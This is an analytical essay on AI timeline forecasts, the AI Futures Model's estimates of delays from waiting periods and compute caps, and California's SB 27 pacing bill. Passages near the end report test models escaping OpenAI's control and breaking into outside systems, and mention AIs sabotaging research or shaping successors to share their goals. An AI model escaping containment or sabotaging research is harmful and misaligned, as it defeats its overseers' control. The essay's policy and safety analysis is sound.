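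More seriously, titotal established that the timelines model had not produced the graph on the main page, which showed time horizons reaching the level of a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland had used a simpler formula, in which each doubling was meant to be 15 per cent easier than the last, and had run out of time to replace it before publication. The project later found that the graph's code did not implement even that formula correctly. In the meantime, Alexander and Kokotajlo had cited new AI models whose results fell on the curve as modest support for the forecast.

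In its reply, the project apologised and noted that the real model's central path was lower in 2025. The new results were above that path, so the wrong graph may well have understated the evidence for an early date. But people who saw new points land on the graph's line reasonably assumed that the line came from the model, and so took the fit as a successful test of the model, which nobody had tested.

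Another reader, Peter Johnson, had prompted several changes before titotal's critique appeared. The largest took better account of diminishing returns to research and added 13 months to Lifland's median under the time-horizon method. Together, Johnson's suggestions moved that median from August 2027 to February 2029, and fixing the bug that titotal found moved it to November 2029. The model's chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent. The project paid Johnson and titotal $500 each under a scheme that rewards people for finding errors.

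The project called shifts of this size normal in a young field. Another example it gave was an influential model of AI takeoff whose median moved from about 2040 to about 2030 after someone fixed an error. If such shifts are normal, users should allow for errors of several years in any such model, including a corrected one.

### Whether to act on a weak model

titotal had no objection to people building rough models for their own interest, but did object to making decisions based on them. In physics, a model needs a strong theoretical justification or a good record against data before anyone relies on it, and titotal thought this one had neither. titotal declined to offer a rival date, and advised people to choose plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid any that would backfire badly if they turned out to be wrong.

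The project replied that people cannot avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is guessing how long lawyers will be in demand, even if they don't put a number on it. The alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, and the project thinks intuition combined with a model does better. It accepted titotal's advice about robust plans, and said that such plans must also work if AI advances quickly.

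Some people who work on AI policy went further and doubted that any plan works well for both fast and slow AI progress. Someone who expects very capable AI within three years might join the current administration now, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade becoming an expert. A compromise could be a poor choice in both cases. On this view, a government that waits for a validated model is also betting on slow progress, because laws take time to pass and the model may arrive too late to inform its decisions.

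The quality of the model matters more for some decisions than for others. In an invented example, a ministry can spend £10 million now on preparations that would save £100 million if superhuman coders arrive by the end of 2027, and nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 10 per cent. Both the original estimate of 55 per cent and the corrected 30 per cent are above this threshold, so the bugs don't affect the decision. If the preparations cost £40 million, the threshold rises to 40 per cent, and the ministry would spend the money only if it relied on the original estimate.

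As with RAND's recommendations, cheap precautions are justified as long as the chance of an early date isn't negligible. Most of titotal's five or six rival extrapolations put superhuman coders within ten years, so a non-negligible chance is plausible even without the superexponential curve. For an expensive or irreversible measure, "better than intuition alone" is too low a standard. Decision-makers can also rely less on any one forecast by preparing measures now that take effect only when a measured sign of rapid progress appears.

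### How readers used it

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. Inference Magazine's review recommended reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to convert readers to its writers' outlook. Some readers saved less for the future or put off having children because of the scenario.

AI 2027 also reached people in government. Congressional staff have played the project's tabletop exercise, along with journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. OpenBrain and the White House face a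 dilemma close to this one in the story, and it could arise whatever the year. Vance was using the paper as a scenario, but one interview remark isn't evidence that the paper changed any policy.

Newspapers more often treated AI 2027 as a prediction of a specific date. When the project published a new model with later dates at the end of 2025, headlines said that an expert had delayed the destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticized several of these articles for implying that the scenario's writers had been confident about 2027. Some also compared the old mode with the new median, which exaggerated the change, and attributed Lifland's results to Kokotajlo.

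These complaints are justified, but the writers contributed to the confusion by putting a year in the title and saying they were aiming for accuracy. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column from the week of publication, Kokotajlo predicted AI agents better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so", so readers who took a date from his prediction understood it correctly.

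### Longer forecasts, then shorter ones

For most of the following year, the forecasts moved away from 2027. The project defines AGI as AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task, and it recorded its writers' median dates for AGI as follows.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

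Lifland's change came partly from corrections to the model and partly from research suggesting that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. The rest came mainly from the project's new AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo also thought that events were running somewhat behind the scenario. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at about 70 to 90 per cent of the speed the scenario had predicted.

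In November 2026 METR published an assessment of research at Anthropic, based on access to the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

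Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated the estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI and calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. An SAR is an AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. TED-AI is essentially what the table calls AGI, so the AGI forecasts had lengthened over nine months and then become much shorter over ten months.

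### Five months ahead on one indicator

The news vindicates the scenario's most modest claim, that 2027 was a plausible year for AI to take over AI research. Anyone who dismissed that possibility because the model was badly built should now take it more seriously. But events match the story less closely than "five months ahead" suggests, and the match lends little support to the original model.

The size of the lead depends on how one compares two measures. The story's multipliers cover only improvements in algorithms, which AI 2027 treats as about half of AI progress, while the 1.7 covers progress as a whole. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, algorithms must improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. OpenBrain reaches that level around the start of 2027, which would make the lead closer to two or three months than five. The lead depends even more on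 where in METR's range the true figure falls. At the lower end, the same conversion gives algorithms improving about 1.5 times as fast, a level OpenBrain reached in early 2026, so reality would be well behind the story.

Even an exact match would not resolve titotal's main objections, because METR's estimate concerns how much AI speeds up research. It doesn't show whether time horizons follow the superexponential curve, whether 10 per cent is the right shrinkage or whether the forecasters chose the right targets. An ordinary exponential combined with more help from AI could produce the same acceleration. The bug in the original program made AI's help too large in the middle of the forecast, so the faulty version might now look more accurate than the corrected one. It would then agree with the data because its errors cancel out, a problem Oreskes and colleagues warned about.

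The same evidence also counts against the project's newer model. Lifland and colleagues report that even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the model had put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent. They describe their search for the cause as preliminary. When they kept only the simulation runs that did reach 1.7, the median date for an SAR was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match an estimated acceleration of 1.2 in May. This sensitivity to one extra observation from the recent past is a reason not to rely on any particular month.

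They checked the result with several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's *research taste*, its ability to choose promising experiments, pointed to the second half of 2027, as did extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated. Extending staff reports of their own productivity pointed to mid-2028. This agreement is encouraging, but several of the methods use data about the same company over the same short period. If Anthropic's recent progress is a temporary burst, they could all be wrong.

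Each later part of the story also needs its own evidence, because research could speed up even if AI systems do as they are told, the attempted Chinese theft fails, or the government acts early.

Unlike the scenario, the November post recommends a policy. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause or substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on course to make an SAR safe. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up research at a leading company, which gives governments a reason to prepare now whichever curve is right. The case for pausing immediately, rather than in 2028 or 2030, depends much more on the forecast. If development continues at full speed, it will be clear by the end of 2027 whether that forecast was right.

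## The AI Futures Model: estimating how long a rule would delay advanced AI

The AI Futures Project replaced the timelines model behind AI 2027 with the AI Futures Model, and in November and December 2026 its researchers used it to estimate how much various rules would slow AI down. Estimating a delay differs from predicting when a milestone will arrive, because an error that shifts the dates with and without the rule by the same amount doesn't change the delay.

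How long a rule would delay advanced AI became a practical question on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay proposing a *waiting period*. Companies would initially wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new AI model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the period. Anthropic would try a 14-day version on its own. It also put off training its next large AI model by six weeks. Most published estimates of the delay these measures would cause came from the AI Futures Model.

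### From computing power to research progress

The model simulates a leading AI company. Human programmers and AI coding agents supply coding labour, which together with computing power determines how many experiments the company runs. The value of each experiment depends on the company's research taste, or how well it chooses what to try. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste.

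Research effort raises *software efficiency*, the amount of capability the company gets from a given amount of computing power. The model multiplies software efficiency by the computing power used in training to get *effective compute*, and derives the AI's abilities from that. More capable AI then supplies more coding labour and better taste, which speeds up research again.

Research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. If *S* is software efficiency, its growth rate is research effort divided by *S*^β, where β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. Taste rises in proportion to effective compute raised to the power *k*. If computing power stays constant and AI does all the research, doubling *S* multiplies taste by 2^*k* and difficulty by 2^β. If *k* is larger than β by 0.15, each doubling takes about 10 per cent less time than the last, which was simply an assumption in the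 AI 2027 model. If *k* is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the last, and takeoff loses speed until the company gets more computing power.

Both outcomes occur in the simulations. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, reports that, with Eli Lifland's settings, 26 per cent of runs went from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and 43 per cent in under three years.

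The first milestone is the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the top human researcher's research taste, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) come next. The gap between superintelligence and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The model is mainly about AI research, and the same post calls its translation into general abilities "very rough". That translation adds a source of error to the dates for TED-AI and superintelligence, but not to those for an SAR.

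### Measured inputs and guesses

Only some of the model's parameters rest on data, and the forecasters describe the rest as "intuitive guesses". The model takes the recent growth of AI abilities from measurements, for example, but the level of ability that counts as an Automated Coder is a judgement. The first version expressed that level as a METR time horizon, as the AI 2027 model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

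In August 2026 the forecasters added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains a simple version in which the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The part above 1 would then take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

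The evidence for the starting figure was thin. A METR experiment suggested 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. Raising the starting figure from 2 to 4 brings the date forward to September 2027, and lowering it to 1.04 pushes the date back to spring 2030. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But one person had chosen the inputs to all three, and the forecasters acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

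Estimating AI's research taste involves similar guesswork. The forecasters measure it in standard deviations among human researchers. Their central estimates of how much it improves in a year at the 2025 pace are 2.3 standard deviations for Lifland, 2.7 for Halstead and 3 for Kokotajlo.

The model leaves out shortages of training data, the automation of chip design and manufacturing, and any shift towards research that needs less computing power. The forecasters adjust the results by hand to account for such things. Halstead, for example, gave each run a 25 per cent chance of a minimum takeoff length of six months, in case real research has slow steps that the model lacks. Since August the forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, which makes them a suitable baseline for measuring a rule's effect.

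### Putting a rule into the model

Until August 2026, the model applied each improvement in algorithms immediately. It now simulates the training run a company needs to turn better algorithms into a better AI model. This change made takeoff somewhat slower in the model and let the forecasters simulate rules that take computing power away from AI development. Users can follow a simulated course of events under a rule on a web page called the policy explorer. The example Lifland links to for the waiting period is a single run, whereas the delays the project quotes are medians of many runs.

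Both of the main rules date from that month. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested that companies might do AI research only with AI models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Alternatively, companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for openly published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. They had worked on these ideas for less than a week and called them tentative. Amodei's 60 to 90 days is at most a third of their nine months.

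During a waiting period, the company continues its research with its best older AI model, so the delay depends on how far that model is behind the new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model makes research twice as fast as people working without AI, and the new one makes it three times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of unaided research instead of 180. It then makes up the missing 60 at the new speed, which takes 20 days. In general, the delay is the waiting period multiplied by (1 − old speed ÷ new speed). If the new model made research only 5 per cent faster than the old one, a 60-day wait would delay research by about three days.

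Each new AI model brings another wait, so the losses add up. Häggström (2026) made a rougher calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Six generations of AI models with a 14-day wait each would give 84 days, assuming no progress happens during the waits. Häggström chose assumptions that favoured Anthropic's policy and still found the result hopelessly small. This is an a fortiori argument of the kind Hodges described. It needs no simulation, but it depends on there being no more than six generations.

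The wording of a rule can matter as much as the length of the wait it requires. Amodei's version covers only AI models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by introducing a series of small improvements. To prevent this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each new version with the last one to complete its wait. The wait would start when the company filed a digital fingerprint of the new version with an auditor. The company could keep training during the wait, because a ban on training would let better algorithms accumulate for later use.

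**A research compute cap** limits the share of computing power that may go to making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log and classify every computing job, and that independent auditors check the totals. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count towards the cap. Their example company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on capabilities research, so a 15 per cent cap would cut that share by about three-quarters.

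Because the cap is a share, the amount of capabilities research it permits grows with the company. In *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a variant of the AI Futures Model, computing power grows by about 180 per cent a year. At that rate, the example company would return to its original amount of capabilities research after 17 months, with the cap still in force.

### The estimates of November and December 2026

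Larsen and Dean published their estimate for the cap on 18 November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave figures for Amodei's measures the day after the essay appeared. A day later, Gould and Bostock (2026) reported their own runs of the project's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

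| Rule | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | SAR | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | TED-AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | SAR | About 2 months | Lifland |
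| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent research compute cap from January 2027 | "Intelligence explosion" | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians. Those for the 60 to 90 day wait come from wide distributions, with what Lifland calls "high uncertainty", and rest on the "generous" assumption that every incremental improvement in an AI model has to wait. Larsen and Dean call their estimate of one year rough and say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. All the estimates came within a month of the forecasters' report that their model had not predicted the acceleration at Anthropic.

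The most surprising result is that a single six-week delay slows advanced AI less than a 14-day waiting period. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks, so the AI model they eventually train starts from better algorithms. The company loses only the help that the new AI model would have given in the meantime. The waiting period applies repeatedly, including when research is fastest. Lifland thinks the AI Futures Model slightly underestimates the effect of the six weeks, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of about ten to reverse the order for TED-AI. Comparing only the lengths of the delays would give the wrong order, so this is a good example of how a model can lead people to an idea that they can then check by reasoning.

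Longer waits also seem to add slightly less delay per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's runs, the 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and the 60-day wait by 2.1 days. This is likely because a longer wait slows progress, so a 60-day-old AI model is less outdated than it would be if progress continued at full speed.

### What a second run can confirm

Gould and Bostock's figures fit well with Lifland's. They are somewhat larger, as expected for a later milestone, because more waits occur before it. The agreement is evidence that other people can run the model and get similar answers, which matters because outsiders found errors in AI 2027's code.

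It is very weak evidence that the figures are accurate, because both sets depend on the same assumptions about research taste and how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI's research taste improves at a sixth of the assumed rate, both sets will be wrong.

Gould and Bostock write that the 126-day delay is a result "in the AI Futures Project's most recent takeoff model". Their title omits this condition and says that a waiting period "would delay ASI by only 126 days", which reads as a fact, precise to the day. The word "only" refers to an earlier essay in which Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals would not delay ASI by that much. This conclusion is more secure than the 126-day figure, since the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of almost three for a 60-day wait to delay ASI by even one year.

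Anthropic's own 14-day experiment is unlikely to settle whether the estimates are right. METR's range for the company's acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, is too wide to detect a delay of a few weeks. But Anthropic could measure how much a new AI model speeds up research, which the delay depends on. During each wait, it could give some research teams the new model for work that doesn't advance capabilities, keep comparable teams on the old one, and compare their speed. If the speedup were much smaller than the AI Futures Model implies, its estimates for every waiting period would be too high.

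### Whether anyone will slow down

In the model, a rule takes effect on the chosen date and companies obey it. The model does not estimate how likely a government is to pass such a rule. In December 2026, a panel from the Swift Centre, an organisation of expert forecasters, estimated a 19 per cent chance that a deliberate slowdown, whether ordered by a government or chosen by companies, would delay advanced AI by a year or more (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*).

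The panel disagreed most about politics. Four forecasters put the chance that government rules would cause at least a month's delay at 25 to 30 per cent, and another four put it at 55 to 70. Those in the lower group tended to expect advanced AI sooner, which would leave a government less time to act. The forecasters also differed on how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year one ranged from 17 to 80 per cent. Several thought that companies' voluntary measures might already have caused a month of delay.

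The panel's 19 per cent is consistent with Larsen and Dean's one-year estimate. Larsen and Dean estimate what would happen if companies adopted the cap, while the panel's figure includes all the futures in which nobody adopts anything. Opponents of regulation would therefore be wrong to cite the 19 per cent as evidence that rules don't work, as would supporters who cited the one-year estimate as a sign that a delay is coming.

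Oscar added the panel's delays to the AI Futures Project's dates without pacing. This made the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later, even though the median delay was about four months. A minority of the delays are long, which raises the average delay to about eight months and moves many of the simulated arrivals past the old median date. The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Oscar doubts this and expects governments to be more likely to act if they have more time.

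Even the panel's forecast will be hard to score. If TED-AI arrives in 2029 after a slowdown, people will still disagree about whether it would otherwise have arrived in 2027 or 2028. Estimating that requires a model of AI progress without the slowdown, which would have the same uncertainties as the AI Futures Model.

### Which conclusions survive different assumptions

In ronbodkin's variant of the model, research taste has two parts. One is picking small experiments whose results carry over to large AI models, which is easy to check and so easy for AI to learn. The other is judging whether a good score reflects real value, which is much harder to check. TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve at the AI Futures Model's rate, but in February 2029 if the second improves only a sixth as fast. Changing this one debatable assumption moves the date by 20 months, at least four times Lifland's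 estimate of the effect of a 60 to 90 day wait.

The estimated delays needn't be as fragile as the estimated dates, because both runs in a comparison share the same assumption. The delay from a waiting period also has an upper limit. The time lost on each new AI model is the wait multiplied by (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed), which is never more than the wait multiplied by the natural logarithm of (new speed ÷ old speed). These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole speed-up in research, so the total delay cannot exceed the wait multiplied by that logarithm, however many AI models the company goes through. If research becomes eight times as fast, a 60-day wait can delay it by at most 125 days.

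Research would have to become about 200 billion times as fast for a 14-day wait to delay advanced AI by a year, so the claim that Anthropic's 14 days will not produce a year's delay holds under any reasonable assumption about takeoff. A 60-day wait would need a speed-up of about 440 times, and a 90-day wait about 58 times. AI 2027's takeoff forecast put the speed-up at 25 times when AI matches the best human researchers, which would limit the delays from 60-day and 90-day waits to 193 and 290 days. Gould and Bostock's conclusion therefore holds for the whole of Amodei's range up to that milestone. After it, research might accelerate enough for a 90-day wait to cause a year's delay.

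The ceiling assumes that research speed depends only on the best AI model the company is allowed to use, and that the rule has no side effects. If a waiting period deterred investors and the company bought fewer chips as a result, the delay could exceed the ceiling.

Part of the ranking of rules is also secure because it doesn't depend on the simulation. A company that obeys a 90-day wait also satisfies a 60-day one, so in this setting the longer wait cannot delay AI less. The order of the compute cap and the waiting period is less certain. The estimated delay is about twelve months for the cap and five for a 90-day wait, but the model leaves out the possibility that companies would switch to research that needs less computing power, which a cap would give them a strong reason to do. The comparison is also between a strict cap and a fairly short wait. With an eightfold speed-up, a nine-month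 wait could delay AI by at most almost 19 months, so the estimates don't show that caps in general work better than waiting periods.

The estimates in days and months are unreliable because they depend on how much faster research becomes, how the law defines a new AI model and how companies adapt, and the forecasters had to guess at all of these. This uncertainty hardly affects the argument that 14 days is too short, but it is a serious problem for a government that follows Larsen and Dean's advice and treats the year gained from a cap as time to negotiate a more durable agreement. If the cap delayed takeoff by only five months, the government could still be negotiating when the danger arrived.

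The model also cannot estimate how much safer a delay would make anyone, so Lifland and Amodei could accept every figure in the table and still disagree. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, and that this probably requires an agreement with China, while Amodei believes much less time could help a great deal.

However much a waiting period delays advanced AI, it also gives a company time to test a new AI model before relying on it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that using older models postpones when an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. Whether 14 or 90 days is enough for testing depends on how long the tests take to find a problem. Safety researchers can study this directly by planting known faults in AI models and timing how long testers take to detect them.

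## California's SB 27: a bill to limit the pace of AI development

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, a week after Amodei's essay appeared. The bill would require the largest AI companies to observe a research compute cap and a waiting period. It leaves blank the two most important numbers, the share of its computing power that a company may use for research and the length of the wait. Legislators will have to supply these numbers and could copy them from the output of an unvalidated model.

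### What the bill would require

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the provisions in most detail. The bill defines "frontier" AI models, the most advanced ones, as those trained using more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. It covers any company that has trained at least one such model and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including computing power and staff pay. Becker said this means the five companies moving fastest, but did not name them (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026).

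From 1 April 2027, these companies would have to keep frontier AI research below a set percentage of their computing power. Training, experiments and running AI agents all count as research. The waiting period requirement would take effect on the same date, with each period running from the last change to an AI model's weights. During that period, the company could train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work. The company could not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to make material improvements to how it designs and trains frontier models. Any change to the weights would restart the waiting period, so a company could not avoid the wait by making many small improvements, as it might under Amodei's wording.

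Companies would also publish monthly reports on what their AI models can do, how they divide their computing power, and how much their staff think AI speeds up their work. Independent evaluators would start checking the reports on 1 October 2028.

From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, could limit the pace of AI progress in other ways or require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. According to Focal News, the agency would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the agency would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

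Only the attorney general could enforce the law, through court orders and fines. The maximum fine for each day of a violation is $1 million or a percentage of the company's global annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves this percentage blank too. At 1 per cent, a violation lasting 100 days could cost a company a full year's revenue. At 0.001 per cent, a company with revenue of $50 billion would risk only $1 million a day, which it might treat as a cost of doing business.

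### Where the mechanisms came from

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to work out ways to pace AI development. Lifland and colleagues responded in August by proposing rules that the United States could adopt alone, including a cap and a waiting period.

The AI Futures Project kept working on these ideas through the autumn. In November, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports. Two weeks later, two of the project's researchers, writing under their forum names, compared the cap with the waiting period in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). They thought it best to combine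 the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect in the long term, but said they might well change their minds about which was better. SB 27 contains the cap, the waiting period and the reports.

Lifland and colleagues, who use the AI Futures Model, disclose that they advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, about SB 27 and are still in discussion with it. The other sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy group Encode. The bill also contains mechanisms that Lifland and colleagues had proposed. These links don't show that Becker or Bonta relied on the model or had seen its results. The blanks in the bill are some evidence that they did not, because Larsen and Dean had published a figure of 15 per cent, with an estimated delay, 19 days before Becker introduced the bill.

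The bill may also have had other sources. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who supports SB 27, writes in the commentary *RTFB* that the bill carries out recommendations from a report by Governor Gavin Newsom's administration and in places goes further. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), Newsom had asked state agencies in September to study mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider reporting of incidents. That list could explain the verified reports, but it doesn't include a compute cap.

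The sponsors' public reasons do not depend on an estimated delay. Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* gives the bill's aim as ensuring that AI safety keeps pace with innovation. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Becker, at the press conference, blamed a race between companies for acceleration "that is eclipsing safety checks". Becker also mentioned misuse and risks to jobs, the economy and the environment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in support, said companies know of basic safety practices but skip them for fear of falling behind.

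Bonta said California has a particular responsibility because the industry is based there, and did not expect Congress to act. The attorney general had sued OpenAI in November over tests in which experimental AI models escaped the company's control and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Focal News reports that OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. Leonie Kessler of the Secure AI Project warned that runaway self-improvement could lead to large-scale cyberattacks.

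These incidents are evidence that companies don't contain their AI models reliably, and this evidence doesn't depend on a model of takeoff. They support better containment more directly than slower research. They support a limit on pace only if Adler and Becker are right that companies neglect safety because they are in a hurry. That claim is plausible, and people inside the companies can testify to it, but a legislator can't determine from it whether research should take 10 or 30 per cent of a company's computing power.

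### Acting before anyone can test the model

The main argument for passing such a bill now is that the evidence needed to validate a model of takeoff would arrive during takeoff, too late to prepare. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is May 2027, and the other forecasters on the post about SB 27 have medians later that year. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed the bill a year earlier because he feared that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that AI may begin to improve itself within a year and that the risk of a badly run law is worth taking.

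This argument also relies on forecasts, some of them from the people who proposed the rules, but it depends on them much less than a calculation of the bill's effect would. A legislator only has to believe that rapid automation of AI research in 2027 is a serious possibility, and that view has support from outside the project, including METR's assessment of Anthropic. Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the July letter separately in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They also concluded that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support, although they found other parts of the letter's case less clear.

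Urgency can justify passing a law with uncertain effects, but the law may still do harm. If the danger is further away than the forecasters think, a strict cap would hold back useful research for years. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so for negotiating national and international rules and doing safety research.

Mowshowitz quotes two OpenAI employees who welcomed SB 27, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called the new bills urgent and hoped that Google would support them. They were speaking for themselves, not their employers. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as Roon, worried about limiting research to a fraction of computing power but supported other provisions.

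That worry is reasonable, because a 15 per cent cap would favour companies with large businesses, whether or not their research was safer. A company with a million chips could use 150,000 for research, while one with 200,000 could use only 30,000. A company that already uses much of its computing power to serve customers could also comply more easily than a company of the same size that does mostly research. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger has argued for restricting companies' internal use of new AI models instead of reallocating computing power.

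Mowshowitz expects opponents to accuse the leading companies of using regulation to keep out rivals. He replies that the restrictions apply only to those companies and would put them at a disadvantage. His reply answers the charge about start-ups, but not the possibility that the cap would help some of the five largest companies at the expense of others.

Another objection is that slowing down would give China the lead. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland and colleagues reply that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker AI models to imitate and weaker algorithms to steal. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which it would keep even if it gave up a few months of research. Parrack acknowledges that the argument might fail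 if export controls on chips failed. The argument also concerns the whole country, whereas a law in one state could give companies a reason to move research elsewhere.

The federal government may also resist. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. However, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that none of the three main AI bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. Those bills would set up a regulator to evaluate advanced AI models and block dangerous ones. Because the regulator would restrict models based on test results, its thresholds could rest on direct measurements, whereas SB 27's cap would apply to a company regardless of what its models turned out to do.

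Three weeks before the bill, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows" what pacing means in practice. Leicht defended the general idea but predicted that policymakers would adopt a flawed version unless someone worked out the mechanisms first. SB 27 at least gives critics a definite text to improve, but a figure chosen in a hurry could become the starting point for every later negotiation simply because it is already on paper.

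### What its supporters think is wrong with it

Lifland and colleagues want the bill to pass but list many faults. The most serious is that the cap and the waiting period apply only to AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. They think algorithms improve so fast that a newly trained model below the threshold could probably outperform the larger, older models allowed after a wait of several months.

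This exemption could limit the effect of any waiting period, however long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's best AI models use 10²⁶ operations, and that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability tenfold every six months. A new model just below the threshold would then be about as good as a six-month-old large one. If the law required a wait of nine months, or even two years, the company would switch to the small model and lose only as much as it would under a six-month wait. Companies and outside testers could check how accurate this is by giving small new models and large old ones the same research tasks.

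When Lifland and colleagues analyse the effects of the cap and the waiting period, they assume that companies use the older AI models that the rule allows, so any delay they calculate applies to SB 27 only if legislators close the exemption or companies choose not to use it. The group recommends removing or revising the exemption.

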